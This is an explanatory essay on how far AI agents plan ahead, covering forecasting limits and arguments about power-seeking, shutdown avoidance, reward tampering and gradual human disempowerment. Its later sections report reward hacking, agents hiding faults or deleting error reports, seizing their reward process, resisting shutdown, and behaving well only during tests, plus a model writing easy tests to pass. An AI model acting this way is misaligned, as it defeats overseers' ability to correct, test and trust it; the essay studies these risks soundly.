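A poor harness could have caused some of these problems, so Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the questions with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in Codex, the harness OpenAI built for its own models. Nearly all the same problems appeared.

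Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Anonymous review would avoid that bias, but it is unreliable in other ways. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if the process were repeated. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and report only the ones that are accepted.

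Newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, have appeared since these runs, so the results are better evidence of how agents fail at open-ended research than of how often the latest ones fail. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more papers and stronger models.

### What people still decide

Unlike tests, which fix the task in advance, workplace records can show which decisions people delegate to agents. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work, from deciding what to study to reporting the results. Output grew in every category between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of the total.

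Interviews with OpenAI's researchers gave similar results. For GPT-6 Astra, researchers on the first and largest stage of training credited people with every central idea they named, according to Infobae. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex. One said his main idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in later training and in safety monitoring credited people with all the central ideas for both models. One interviewee had no confidence that people would keep this advantage for long.

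Records from real work can also show problems that a success rate leaves out. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, OpenAI's staff reported that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of human effort to correct. They evidently still find the agents worth using. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October at list prices, and 27 of 28 researchers in an internal poll preferred the newest internal model to help from a mid-career engineer using a 2024 model.

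Such surveys are weak evidence about how far ahead agents can plan. People may value an agent mainly because it saves them typing, and OpenAI's employees have reasons to think well of its products. The company also builds the agents, supplies the tasks, runs the classifier and chooses which results to publish. It deserves credit for publishing unflattering results, such as the 25% success rate on serving code, but nobody outside the company can rerun the tasks.

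Outside investigators can check some of this if a company gives them access. METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic's internal data when it studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic then redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk, along with the analysis of what might slow progress.

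## Forecasting tournaments, weather models and the limits of prediction

How far ahead an AI system can plan depends partly on its skill and partly on how predictable the world is. A better agent would have looked up the price of the metal cubes before selling them at a loss. Even the most capable agent could not predict in January whether it will rain on a particular evening in June.

### How fast errors grow

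In a *chaotic* system, two situations that start out almost identical soon become very different, even if the rules are fixed and involve no chance. Forecasters can't measure the starting situation perfectly, so their forecasts gradually move away from what actually happens. Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues, in *Predictability*, a review of the subject, give the time for which a forecast stays usable as roughly

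T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

where δ₀ is the error in the starting measurement, Δ is the largest error the forecaster can tolerate, and λ, the *Lyapunov exponent*, is the rate at which small errors grow.

Suppose errors in a temperature forecast double every two days, so their exponential growth rate λ is about 0.35 per day, and the forecaster can tolerate an error of 8 degrees.

| Error in the starting measurement | Usable forecast |
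|---|---|
| 0.5 degrees | 8 days |
| 0.05 degrees | 14.6 days |
| 0.005 degrees | 21.3 days |

Each tenfold improvement in the measurement adds the same 6.6 days. Forecasting a whole year ahead would take a starting measurement more than 10⁵³ times as accurate as the first one. If errors grew half as fast, all the times in the table would double, but the growth rate is a property of the system that better instruments can't change. *How Far Can We Trust Chaos?* (2025) gives the conventional rule that useful prediction ends after two or three times 1/λ, which here means six to nine days.

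Error growth rates vary enormously between systems. The time 1/λ is about 5 million years for the solar system and about five minutes for some chemical reactions. The rate can also change over time within one system. *Lyapunov Exponents in Power Systems* (2026) describes a study of daily peak electricity demand in Tunisia, where λ rose substantially after 2000 as air conditioning spread. Demand had come to depend more on the weather, so a forecaster with the same skill could no longer predict it as far ahead.

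The formula is optimistic because it assumes that the forecaster's model is perfect and that very small errors grow at the same rate as larger ones. In the atmosphere, an error about a single thundercloud can grow much faster than an error about a storm system. According to *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems* (2019), if the growth rate rises fast enough as errors get smaller, there is a limit to how far ahead one can forecast, however precise the measurements. For example, if the first tenfold improvement in precision adds five days and each later one adds half as much as the one before, all the improvements together will never add more than ten days.

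### Weather forecasts

Weather is the best-measured case, because forecasters make predictions every day and soon learn whether they were right. The traditional limit for predicting the weather on a particular day is about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces this limit to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the atmosphere. Later estimates are only slightly longer. A 2019 study by Zhang and colleagues found that a tenfold reduction in current errors in forecasts' starting conditions would extend useful forecasts to about 15 days outside the tropics.

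AI weather models learn from decades of past weather. They typically predict the next few hours, then use that prediction as the starting point for the next step. In 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began issuing AI forecasts alongside its physics-based ones. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, the AI model's errors are 5–15% lower for most variables, up to 15 days ahead. For rain, this extends useful forecasts by up to a day.

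The AI model also has weaknesses. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) found that the physics-based model's raw forecasts of wind speed near the ground were substantially better than the AI model's at every range. ECMWF's *Known AIFS ENS forecasting issues* warns that physically impossible patterns can appear in its AI forecasts beyond ten days, particularly under high ground.

Weather forecasts retain some skill after two weeks, and *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (2026) reports that machine-learning corrections improve ECMWF's forecasts even in the fourth week. But forecasts at that range predict average conditions, such as whether a week will be unusually warm. ECMWF still describes forecasting the third and fourth weeks as very challenging.

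An AI model can keep producing realistic weather long after it can no longer predict the actual weather. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran nine models for two simulated years. One reached impossible values after eight or nine days. Another, Pangu-Weather, stayed within reasonable limits but stopped reproducing the seasons. The most stable model, Aurora, still produced realistic weather at the end of the two years, and it recovered realistic weather even when the researchers replaced its starting data with a picture of a cat.

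Realistic-looking weather in a month-ahead forecast is no evidence that the forecast is right. A language model's five-year plan for selling bicycle lamps can likewise be convincing, with plausible competitors and sales figures that have little to do with what will happen.

### Thirty days with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim challenged the two-week limit using GraphCast, a Google DeepMind weather model. They ran forecasts from 732 starting times in 2020. For each one, they compared the forecast with the weather that followed, adjusted the starting conditions to reduce the error, and repeated this many times. The adjustments were about as large as ordinary errors in estimates of the atmosphere's state.

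Adjusting the starting conditions reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the starting times, Vonich and Hakim fitted the starting conditions to 32 days of later weather. The resulting forecasts stayed useful by a common standard for 27.5 days, and were still detectably better than the unadjusted ones at 33 days.

A real forecaster couldn't do this, because adjusting a forecast that starts on 1 June requires the weather records for the rest of June. This is like the conference organiser counting her guests on the day and then changing her January assumptions until they give the right number. The new assumptions might be closer to the truth, or they might contain new mistakes that cancel the old ones.

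The corrections would also be hard to guess in advance. When Vonich and Hakim added the average correction to every starting time, the error fell by only 1–2%. Corrections for one day helped little a few days later. Vonich and Hakim say finding such starting conditions in real time remains an open problem.

The researchers tested whether the adjusted starting conditions were more accurate by running Pangu-Weather with them. Its four-day forecast error fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Pangu-Weather could use only part of the adjusted information, but the difference suggests that many of the changes were compensating for faults in GraphCast.

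A follow-up study gives more reason for doubt. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) kept the starting conditions fixed and adjusted GraphCast itself to fit the later weather. This reduced the error over ten days by 76%, almost as much as the 79% from adjusting the starting conditions. A correction with only 1,536 adjustable numbers, about 0.004% of the model's size, still reduced the error at day ten by 71%.

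If two such different changes work equally well, we can't tell from a good fit what was wrong with the original forecast. Vonich and Hakim now say it is uncertain whether their 30-day result shows that the natural limit of prediction is longer, because some of the improvement may be overfitting. Large weather patterns may be predictable beyond two weeks, but nobody has yet produced such a forecast without knowing the outcome.

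### Politics and other human affairs

Nobody has measured a Lyapunov exponent for politics or business, and people can change their behaviour when they hear a forecast. Researchers instead test forecasts in these fields by running tournaments, in which participants give probabilities for many events and are scored once the outcomes are known. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens.

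Starting in the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 28,000 forecasts from 284 political experts. He later reported that their accuracy fell towards chance about five years ahead. From 2011 he helped run a team in a forecasting tournament funded by the US government, where most questions covered less than a year. The team's best participants, whom he called superforecasters, were more accurate 300 days ahead than ordinary participants were 100 days ahead. So skill can extend the forecast range considerably, at least within a year.

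In a 2023 follow-up, Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of 5, 10 and 25 years. They chose forecasts of which countries would have nuclear weapons and where national borders would lie, both of which change slowly. Specialists did better than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster on topics where expertise had given no advantage in shorter-range forecasts.

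Human affairs therefore have no single limit on prediction comparable to the two weeks for weather. Nuclear weapons programmes take years and need facilities that specialists know about, which may be why expertise helped in forecasting them. A border, by contrast, can change within months of a government's collapse.

### AI against human forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute compares AI systems with people on a test, ForecastBench. According to Epoch AI, the test takes market questions from prediction markets, where the price already gives a probability, and dataset questions from databases on topics such as share prices and armed conflicts. Scores run from 0 to 100, and an uninformed guess gets 50.

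The statistician Nate Silver predicted that AI would match the best human forecasters in 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen predicted one or two, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*. *AIA Forecaster*, published by one system's developers in November 2025, claimed that the system's results were statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters. The institute drew a similar conclusion about several systems in 2026, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, so Cowen's prediction was much closer if these findings hold up.

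The comparison is indirect because the superforecasters last answered questions in 2024 and the newer AI systems answered different ones. The institute adjusts scores for question difficulty, but acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but some of its objections are reasonable. Its *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems keep improving while the human score stays fixed. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* cites a leaderboard on which superforecasters scored 80.3 on market questions and the nearest AI system scored 75.8. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* notes that many questions are about weather, sport and finance, where access to data may matter more than judgement.

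The AI systems also had help on the market questions, because they could see the market price. *The copier line* found that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than if they had copied the price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it.

Hindsight may also affect some claims of parity. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, discusses an AI system with a Brier score of 0.108, compared with 0.111 for superforecasters. The system answered after the outcomes were known, so its web searches could have found the answers. Its developers detected such leaks in only 1.65% of search results, but the difference in scores is also tiny. The review concludes that nobody has tested the parity claims rigorously enough to rule out leaks or chance.

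The forecasting site Metaculus runs tournaments in which AI systems and professional forecasters answer the same questions. The professionals clearly won the early ones. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* later extended a trend to July 2026 and estimated that the best AI systems would score about 31 and the top professionals 36. It predicted that the AI systems would catch up in about six months, though some people in the field thought AI was improving faster.

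Nearly all this evidence covers weeks or months. Metaculus's tournament questions generally must resolve within a few months so the organisers can announce a winner. ForecastBench includes some forecasts as far as ten years ahead, but it only began in 2024. A model released in early 2026 can only have been scored on forecasts of less than a year. No one yet knows whether AI systems are better than people at five-year forecasts.

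### Barak and Edelman's argument

In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman use the limits of prediction to argue that AI is unlikely to take control from humanity. They accept for the sake of argument that someone could build a powerful AI with long-term goals, but they doubt that it would have a large advantage over people who use AI for shorter tasks.

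They call a goal short-term if people can judge the finished product on its own merits. Designing a bridge, writing a program and winning at chess all count. A ten-year company strategy is a long-term goal, because nobody can confidently assess it before carrying it out.

They argue that as forecasts look further ahead, even the best forecaster eventually does no better than a simple rule, so extra intelligence is most valuable at middle range. They cite Tetlock's advice to forecasters to skip both the questions that simple rules can answer and those that nobody can. A company with AI engineers would have a big advantage over one without them, but replacing its human chief executive with an AI would add much less.

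Barak and Edelman's second argument is about training. A system rewarded only at the end of a long task will rarely receive useful feedback if any step may lead to a dead end. With a 5% risk at each step, only 0.6% of attempts would reach the end of a 100-step task. They conclude that developers will train powerful systems mainly on short-term objectives.

They also use test scores from Swedish army recruits. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, chief executives of large companies 0.85 and mayors 0.6, which they take as a sign that long-term decisions depend less on raw intelligence. This is weak evidence, because in the same data chief executives' scores rise with the size of their company, from 0.4 for the smallest firms to 0.85 for the largest. Differences between recruits are also a poor guide to a system that could read every contract a company has ever signed.

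### Kosoy's and Christiano's replies

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, replied that Barak and Edelman had misapplied chaos theory. Weather stays within fixed bounds, so after a few weeks a forecast is no better than the seasonal average. Wealth and technology have no such bounds on the timescales that matter, and have kept growing for a long time. A planner could therefore gain a lasting advantage by building them up, without predicting events in detail.

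Suppose one company grows by 10% a year and another, with a better manager, by 12%. After 20 years the second is 43% larger than it would have been at the slower rate. Good and bad years partly cancel out, while the extra growth adds up, so the manager's advantage becomes clearer over time even though each year is still just as unpredictable.

Barak answered that a simple rule can capture most of the predictable part of the future, such as steady growth, and that the rest is noise. He added that complicated strategies are more sensitive to noise than simple ones. Even if a simple rule can predict growth, it may not be enough to produce it. Kosoy remained sceptical of the claim unless Barak could make it more precise.

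Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, argued that systems with only short-range skills could still cause long-range trouble. A company might reward an AI for software that appears to work well, which would also reward it for hiding faults, for example by deleting error reports. If the company discovers this and trains against it, the AI may learn to stop tampering, or it may learn to tamper only when nobody will ever find out. Learning to avoid discovery forever would give it a reason to care about events long after the task is finished. Christiano guessed a 40% chance of serious problems with tampering if developers kept using similar methods.

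Edelman replied that companies would try to prevent such behaviour because they would suffer much of the harm themselves. Christiano's argument doesn't depend on predicting the distant future, so appealing to chaos doesn't refute it. METR's records of reward hacking support the first step of his argument, but they don't show that training against cheating leads to more patient deception.

The weather results support Barak and Edelman on prediction. AI models have reduced forecast errors in the first two weeks, but the third and fourth weeks remain hard to predict. The tournaments don't yet test their claim because so few long-range forecasts have been scored. METR's growing time horizons don't refute it either, since a finished program is a short-term product by Barak and Edelman's definition, even if it takes a person a week to write.

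Their argument is weaker for management than for prediction. In Andon Labs' year-long vending simulation, the best agents of early 2026 earned far less than they could have, and success depended more on ordinary business skills than on long forecasts. A real company is far less predictable than a simulated vending machine, but its managers probably also have room to improve before they reach the limits of prediction.

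### Reaching goals without detailed predictions

Replanning every few steps limits how long errors can grow. If errors double every two days, an uncorrected error becomes 32 times as large in ten days, but it grows by only 41% between measurements if the planner takes a new one each day. For this reason, ECMWF runs its AI models four times a day, each time from new observations.

Replanning is only useful if the planner can still act on new information, so it is often worth keeping options open. Suppose the conference organiser wants to hold a dinner outdoors in June. There is a 30% chance of rain, a washed-out dinner would cost her £8,000, and a marquee costs £3,000. For £500 she can reserve the marquee and decide three days before the dinner whether to hire it. The forecast at that point is right 90% of the time, whether or not it is going to rain.

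| Plan | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| No marquee | £2,400 |
| Hire the marquee in January | £3,000 |
| Reserve it and decide three days before | £1,760 |

The reservation is the cheapest plan, although it depends on a forecast made only three days ahead. In January she only needs to know how often it rains in June and that a better forecast will come later.

She can also shape events so that she has less to predict. If she sells only 300 tickets, she doesn't need to know in January how many people would like to come. A late-delivery penalty in the caterer's contract makes the caterer more likely to arrive on time, whatever else is happening that week. Similarly, a chess program that forces checkmate doesn't need to predict which reply the opponent will choose, because every reply leads to the same result.

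Chaos can make outcomes easier to shape, because small pushes can have large effects. In the 1980s NASA sent an old spacecraft to a comet with very little fuel by using small pushes that the gravity of the Earth, Moon and Sun amplified. Engineers had to keep correcting the course and know precisely what each push would do, whereas nobody knows the effects of a price cut or a speech that precisely.

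These methods work less well when feedback arrives too late, when a step can't be undone, or when other people are trying to shape the same events. If a rival signs an exclusive deal with the shops first, the lamp company will have nowhere to sell its lamps, however often it replans. An agent with more money or authority can reserve more options and set more of the terms, so it can achieve more with the same short-range forecasts.

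## Arguments that long-range planners would narrow human choices

Keeping options open helps a planner reach its goals, but it can leave fewer options for everyone else. An agent that provisionally books every hall in a city for June keeps its own plans flexible but prevents anyone else from holding a conference there that month.

People could also lose choices in other ways. A planner might restrict their choices to protect them from harm it foresees, or people might hand over one decision after another until they have few left to make. These two arguments depend on foresight to very different degrees.

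### Planners that gather options for themselves

Suppose an agent has to choose between two doors. The left door opens onto a corridor to one room, and the right door onto a corridor to three. The agent will stay for good in whichever room it enters. Its goal is unknown, so each room has a random reward and the corridors have none. Each room is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the right door is the better choice three times out of four. An agent that looks only one step ahead sees two corridors with no reward and has no reason to prefer either.

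*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves general results of this kind. It defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measures it by how well the agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible reward functions. If the rewards in the example are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the agent's power is 0.5 in the left corridor and 0.75 in the right one.

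The theorems don't require random rewards. Any four different rewards, such as 9, 5, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the rooms in 24 ways, and only six of these put the 9 behind the left door. Turner and colleagues prove that if two actions lead to separate sets of outcomes, and the larger set contains a copy of the smaller one, at least as many assignments favour the larger set as the smaller.

Shutdown worries people most because a switched-off agent stays in a single state permanently. Under most reward functions, an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future does better by avoiding that state. In Pac-Man, for example, dying leads to one "game over" screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible long-run outcomes. Survival therefore earns more reward under most ways of rewarding the game's states, even though most of these look nothing like the usual score.

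Turner and colleagues' proofs cover agents that act optimally in a fully observable world with a finite number of states. They also give an example in which seeking power is suboptimal for most reward functions. They conjecture that agents with very long horizons would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but say they don't yet formally understand when seeking power takes it away from anyone else.

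### What random goals say about trained systems

Developers don't choose a system's goals by shuffling rewards. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) illustrates this with his own values. He might value helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone could swap the two numbers on paper, but that doesn't mean he could easily have grown up with the swapped values. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of assignments that favour crime, but it doesn't make him any more likely to commit one.

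He also changes the shutdown example by replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. By the same counting argument, most reward functions would favour entering Dreamland. If so, designers have an easy way to neutralise a dangerous agent. If a sensible agent would instead treat all of Dreamland as one outcome, then we can infer little from the number of states about whether it would accept an ordinary shutdown. I think this is his most damaging objection, because it shows how much the result depends on how one divides the world into states.

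Even if power is useful for most goals, there may be things an agent won't do to get it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it. The argument supports a prediction of catastrophe only if agents want power so much that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it. The theorems don't show that agents would want power this much, and their definition of power is compatible with an agent that wants power in order to help people.

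In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to study how an agent with random desires would choose. He found that its choices would be biased towards leaving less to chance, keeping the same desires, and having more choices later. The last bias partly supports Turner and colleagues. But as Thorstad reports, Gallow argues that disempowering people might reduce the agent's options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with. This offers little reassurance if the agent could keep people around while controlling what they do.

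Two later papers extend the theorems towards systems that people might train. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that agents act optimally. It shows that the tendency also appears in any *retargetable* decision-maker, meaning roughly that changing its goal can redirect it towards many different outcomes. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) considers an agent that has learned a goal in training and then meets a new situation in which it can avoid shutdown. Many goals would have earned the same rewards in training and differ only in situations that did not come up there. The paper shows that switching between these goals can redirect the agent away from shutdown.

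This partly answers Thorstad, because the goals need only be undetermined by the training data, not random. But it doesn't show which of those goals training tends to produce. Thorstad accepts that training can go wrong this way. When keys were plentiful, one agent that had learned to open chests with keys began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. He argues that systems trained on most of human knowledge are much less likely to make such mistakes. To illustrate this, he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused. But a sensible answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about behaviour on long tasks. The agent in Anthropic's shop, for example, soon abandoned its own sensible policy on discounts.

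### Caring about the future without foreseeing it

*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that the possibility of human override is a risk to any goal that takes time to achieve, but concedes that an agent that doesn't plan that far ahead won't take the risk into account. Such an agent has no reason to prevent a shutdown. The risk also grows with the length of the job. If there is a 0.1% chance each day that someone will stop the agent, it can almost ignore the risk on a one-day job, but over a year the risk is about 31%. The paper acknowledges that hardware failures and competitors pose similar risks, so the argument doesn't show that people would be the agent's main concern.

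An agent with poor foresight could still narrow human choices, because it can take account of distant rewards that it can't predict in detail, as MuZero did through its value estimates. For example, it could learn that having money and permissions usually leads to higher reward, and collect them without any plan for using them.

Uncertainty can make it more valuable to keep options open. An organiser who knew how many people would come in June would book one hall, while one who had no idea might reserve three. A planner that can't forecast far ahead is less likely to carry out an elaborate scheme against its owners, but it may have more reason to hold on to resources that other people need.

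### The proposal to ban long-term planning agents

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt, Bengio, Hadfield and Russell, 2024), published in *Science*, makes the best-known policy argument about long-range planners. It defines a *long-term planning agent* as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer those that it expects to serve a goal better over a long time horizon. The main example is an agent trained by reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) to maximise its reward over a long period.

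Suppose a company trains an agent to run an online shop and rewards it for profit. The agent receives the reward through some physical process, such as a number sent by an accounting system. A sufficiently capable agent might work out that controlling this process would bring more reward than selling things. People could take that control back, so the agent would have a reason to stop them. The chance of interruption never quite reaches zero, so the agent could always use more resources to reduce it.

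Cohen set out the assumptions behind this argument in a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy. The agent must be at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about the world, and it must act rationally when it is uncertain. It must not rule out in advance that interfering with its reward would be worthwhile, and experimenting with the reward must not have too great a downside for it. A successful takeover must also be possible. He stressed that the argument describes one class of agents and doesn't predict which agents companies will build.

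A developer can't simply test whether an agent would take such an opportunity. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from CHAI, the Berkeley institute where Cohen was a research fellow, argues that a realistic test gives the agent a chance to escape, but that a capable agent may see through an unrealistic one and behave well until it is over. Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that years of successful tests on weaker agents would provide no evidence about the first agent able to recognise a test.

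Cohen and colleagues therefore propose that governments forbid developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and strictly control the resources needed to build them. In the interview, Cohen suggested using training computation as a rough indicator of capability, and exempting systems that only imitate people. He accepted that the rule would also stop some harmless systems, and said governments should relax it once researchers know how to make long-term planning agents safe.

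*Existential risks from AI?* (2024), a blog post, objects that the *Science* article misdescribes reinforcement learning. A reward in training only makes the action that led to it more likely next time. The system doesn't have to want rewards, just as a thermostat doesn't have to want warmth. This is a good reply to the assumption that every system trained with rewards will try to get more of them. It is weaker against a system that explicitly compares futures by their predicted reward, as MuZero does and the *Science* definition describes. The post also argues that engineers who gave a system self-interest would surely add a sense of morality, which assumes that they know how to add one.

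Osogami (2025), in *AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences*, shares the concern but thinks training computation is the wrong thing to measure. Much of an agent's planning ability now comes from computation it does while running, which a threshold such as the European Union's 10²⁵ training operations doesn't count. Osogami would instead limit how many actions an agent may take in a row on its own. If experience shows that sequences of up to 99 actions carry very low risk, regulators could allow 100, and keep raising the limit in the same way.

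Osogami's rule has the advantage that a regulator can count actions without observing the whole state of the world. But one action can be as small as a click or as large as starting a program that runs for a month. The rule also assumes that developers can identify and exclude any single action that is harmful in itself, which is harder when the harm depends on circumstances, as with an order for 5,000 lamps.

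The proposed ban has a similar problem with its central term, because an agent can finish long tasks without looking far ahead. A ban based on task length would cover ordinary coding agents, while one based on lookahead depth would require regulators to find out what happens inside a network. Cohen's wording, based on what a system is designed to optimise, avoids both problems but depends on how developers describe their training. If Barak and Edelman are right that planning very far ahead brings little advantage, the ban would prevent less harm than its supporters expect, but it would also sacrifice fewer benefits.

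### Planners that restrict people for their own good

A planner can leave people with fewer choices even if it has no self-interested goals. Suppose an assistant manages a woman's savings and predicts that the café she wants to open will fail. It could tell her so, or it could delay transferring her money, leave the cheapest premises off the list it gives her, or refuse to help. Philosophers call the last three *paternalism*, which means interfering with someone's choices without their consent to benefit them.

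In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill discusses a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, Mill thinks the bystander should warn a competent adult and let him decide, since only he can judge whether crossing is worth the risk.

Under Mill's distinction, the case for paternalism depends on how good the forecast is. An assistant can predict what will happen if someone deletes her only copy of a contract, but it almost certainly can't reliably predict whether her café will fail in five years. Forecasting tournaments have not yet shown that any AI system can beat people at such questions. The danger is a planner that forecasts well only over short periods but treats its long-range predictions as facts. Even a perfect forecast of the café's profits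 would not show whether she would rather try and fail than not try at all.

The off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues introduced in 2016, shows why uncertainty can make an AI defer to people. In the game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide whether to switch it off. Suppose the conference organiser's agent is considering a dinner on a boat. It estimates a 60% chance she would like the idea, an outcome worth 10, and a 40% chance she would hate it, an outcome worth −10.

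| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Book the boat without asking | 2 |
| Drop the idea | 0 |
| Ask her, if she always decides correctly | 6 |

Asking the person is best because she stops the plan exactly when it would be bad for her. If *U* is the plan's unknown value to her, the value of asking is the average of max(*U*, 0), which is never lower than the value of going ahead without asking or of dropping the plan.

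The result fails if the person makes too many mistakes. When the stakes are equal, as they are here, the agent should ask only if she is less likely to be wrong than it is. An agent that is 60% sure should ask unless she is wrong more than 40% of the time, but one that is 99% sure should go ahead without her even if she is wrong only 2% of the time. The agent therefore has less reason to ask as it learns more about her wishes.

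The agent's confidence may also be mistaken. In 2018 Ryan Carey showed that an agent with wrong assumptions about what people value can lose its incentive to accept shutdown, which is when people most need to be able to shut it down. Garber, Subramani and colleagues found in 2024 that an agent with information the person can't see will sometimes do best by avoiding shutdown, even if the person is perfectly rational. A long-range planner would often have such information, because it may have examined thousands of futures that nobody has time to review.

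In the game, limited foresight gives an agent more reason to defer, as long as its confidence matches its accuracy. An agent that knows it can't predict how the café will do in its fifth year has a reason to leave the decision to the owner, who can't predict that either but knows better than the agent how much she wants a café.

### People who hand over their decisions

The third argument, from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), is that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI systems take over most of these roles, people lose a source of influence that they may never have noticed, even if they keep the right to vote and to choose what they buy. This could happen without any single AI system planning far ahead or restricting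 anyone.

For example, a government that gets most of its money from taxes on wages loses revenue when its citizens are poor or on strike. If most of its money came from a few AI companies instead, it would have less reason to listen to those citizens. The effects could reinforce each other, because companies that no longer need workers might use their wealth to influence laws, and the new laws might make it easier to replace the remaining workers. Kulveit and colleagues think this could eventually leave humanity permanently unable to change course.

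People could lose choices through a series of decisions that each look sensible. A conference organiser might first let an agent deal with the caterers, then the hall, then the programme. After five years, nobody in her office would know which hotels are reliable, so her approval of the agent's plan would be a formality. She could still refuse it, but she would have no alternative plan.

A common reply is that people could ask their AI systems for help. If each person had an assistant that served their interests, it could warn them that they were losing influence and help them organise against it. On this view, the scenario comes back to the older problem of AI systems that don't do what their users want. Kulveit and colleagues answer that good assistants don't remove competition. A company may replace people because its rivals will, even if it knows that keeping them in charge is better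 for society.

Critics also point out that people can keep power without working. Retired people vote, own shares and influence politicians, and earlier machines replaced most farm workers without weakening democracy. But the farm workers found other jobs where employers needed them, and the argument concerns a future with few such jobs. I think Kulveit and colleagues identify a plausible mechanism, but they don't show how fast it would work or at what point it would become irreversible.

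Limited foresight in AI agents does little to prevent them from narrowing human choices. Agents only have to do short tasks well enough and cheaply enough for people to stop doing them, and a series of short tasks can add up to most of a job. Unreliability slows this process, because people keep their own skills when they often have to step in. At OpenAI, high-level planning was still a very small part of the agents' output in 2026.

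### Shorter horizons and human approval

The most direct remedy is to train agents to pursue only near-term rewards. Cohen described one such design, Boxed Myopic AI, to the Center for AI Policy. The agent works with a person in a sealed room, and its task ends before the door opens. It might accurately predict how its advice would affect the world, but nothing that happened outside could change its reward. An agent in a sealed room can't run an online shop, though, and Cohen acknowledged that the design would be inconvenient for many commercial uses.

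Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a more practical version in 2025, called MONA, for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything that follows from it, whereas MONA rewards it only for its immediate result and for an overseer's judgement of how useful it is likely to be later. The agent can still work towards distant goals, but only through steps whose value the overseer can see in advance.

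In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, earning a reward if the program passed. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were easy to pass. Under MONA, writing easy tests earned nothing, because the reward for the second step no longer influenced the first, and the overseer had no reason to approve of poor tests.

An agent trained with MONA can't learn a good long-range strategy that its overseer doesn't recognise as good. If AlphaZero's trainers had scored each move by whether a human expert approved, it would probably have learned to play like a very consistent human expert. Approval also takes time, and an overseer who has to judge 400 steps may stop reading them carefully. MONA doesn't prevent the agent from cheating within a single step, such as by writing a misleading message that wins approval.

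Cohen (2026), in *The loss of control of AI*, considers three approaches: short horizons, imitation of humans, and pessimism, which means judging an action by the worst outcome the agent finds plausible. He concludes that all three seem to make systems less capable, so developers who adopt them could lose out to those who don't. He therefore calls for international coordination. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) goes further and proposes "Scientist AI", a system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. People would then have to act themselves, or give up some of the safety by connecting it to a system that acts.

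### Penalties for changing what others can do

Instead of shortening an agent's horizon, designers can charge it for its side effects. *Attainable utility preservation*, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli proposed in 2020, subtracts a penalty from the reward for each action:

λ × average of |*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *Qᵢ*(*s*, nothing)|

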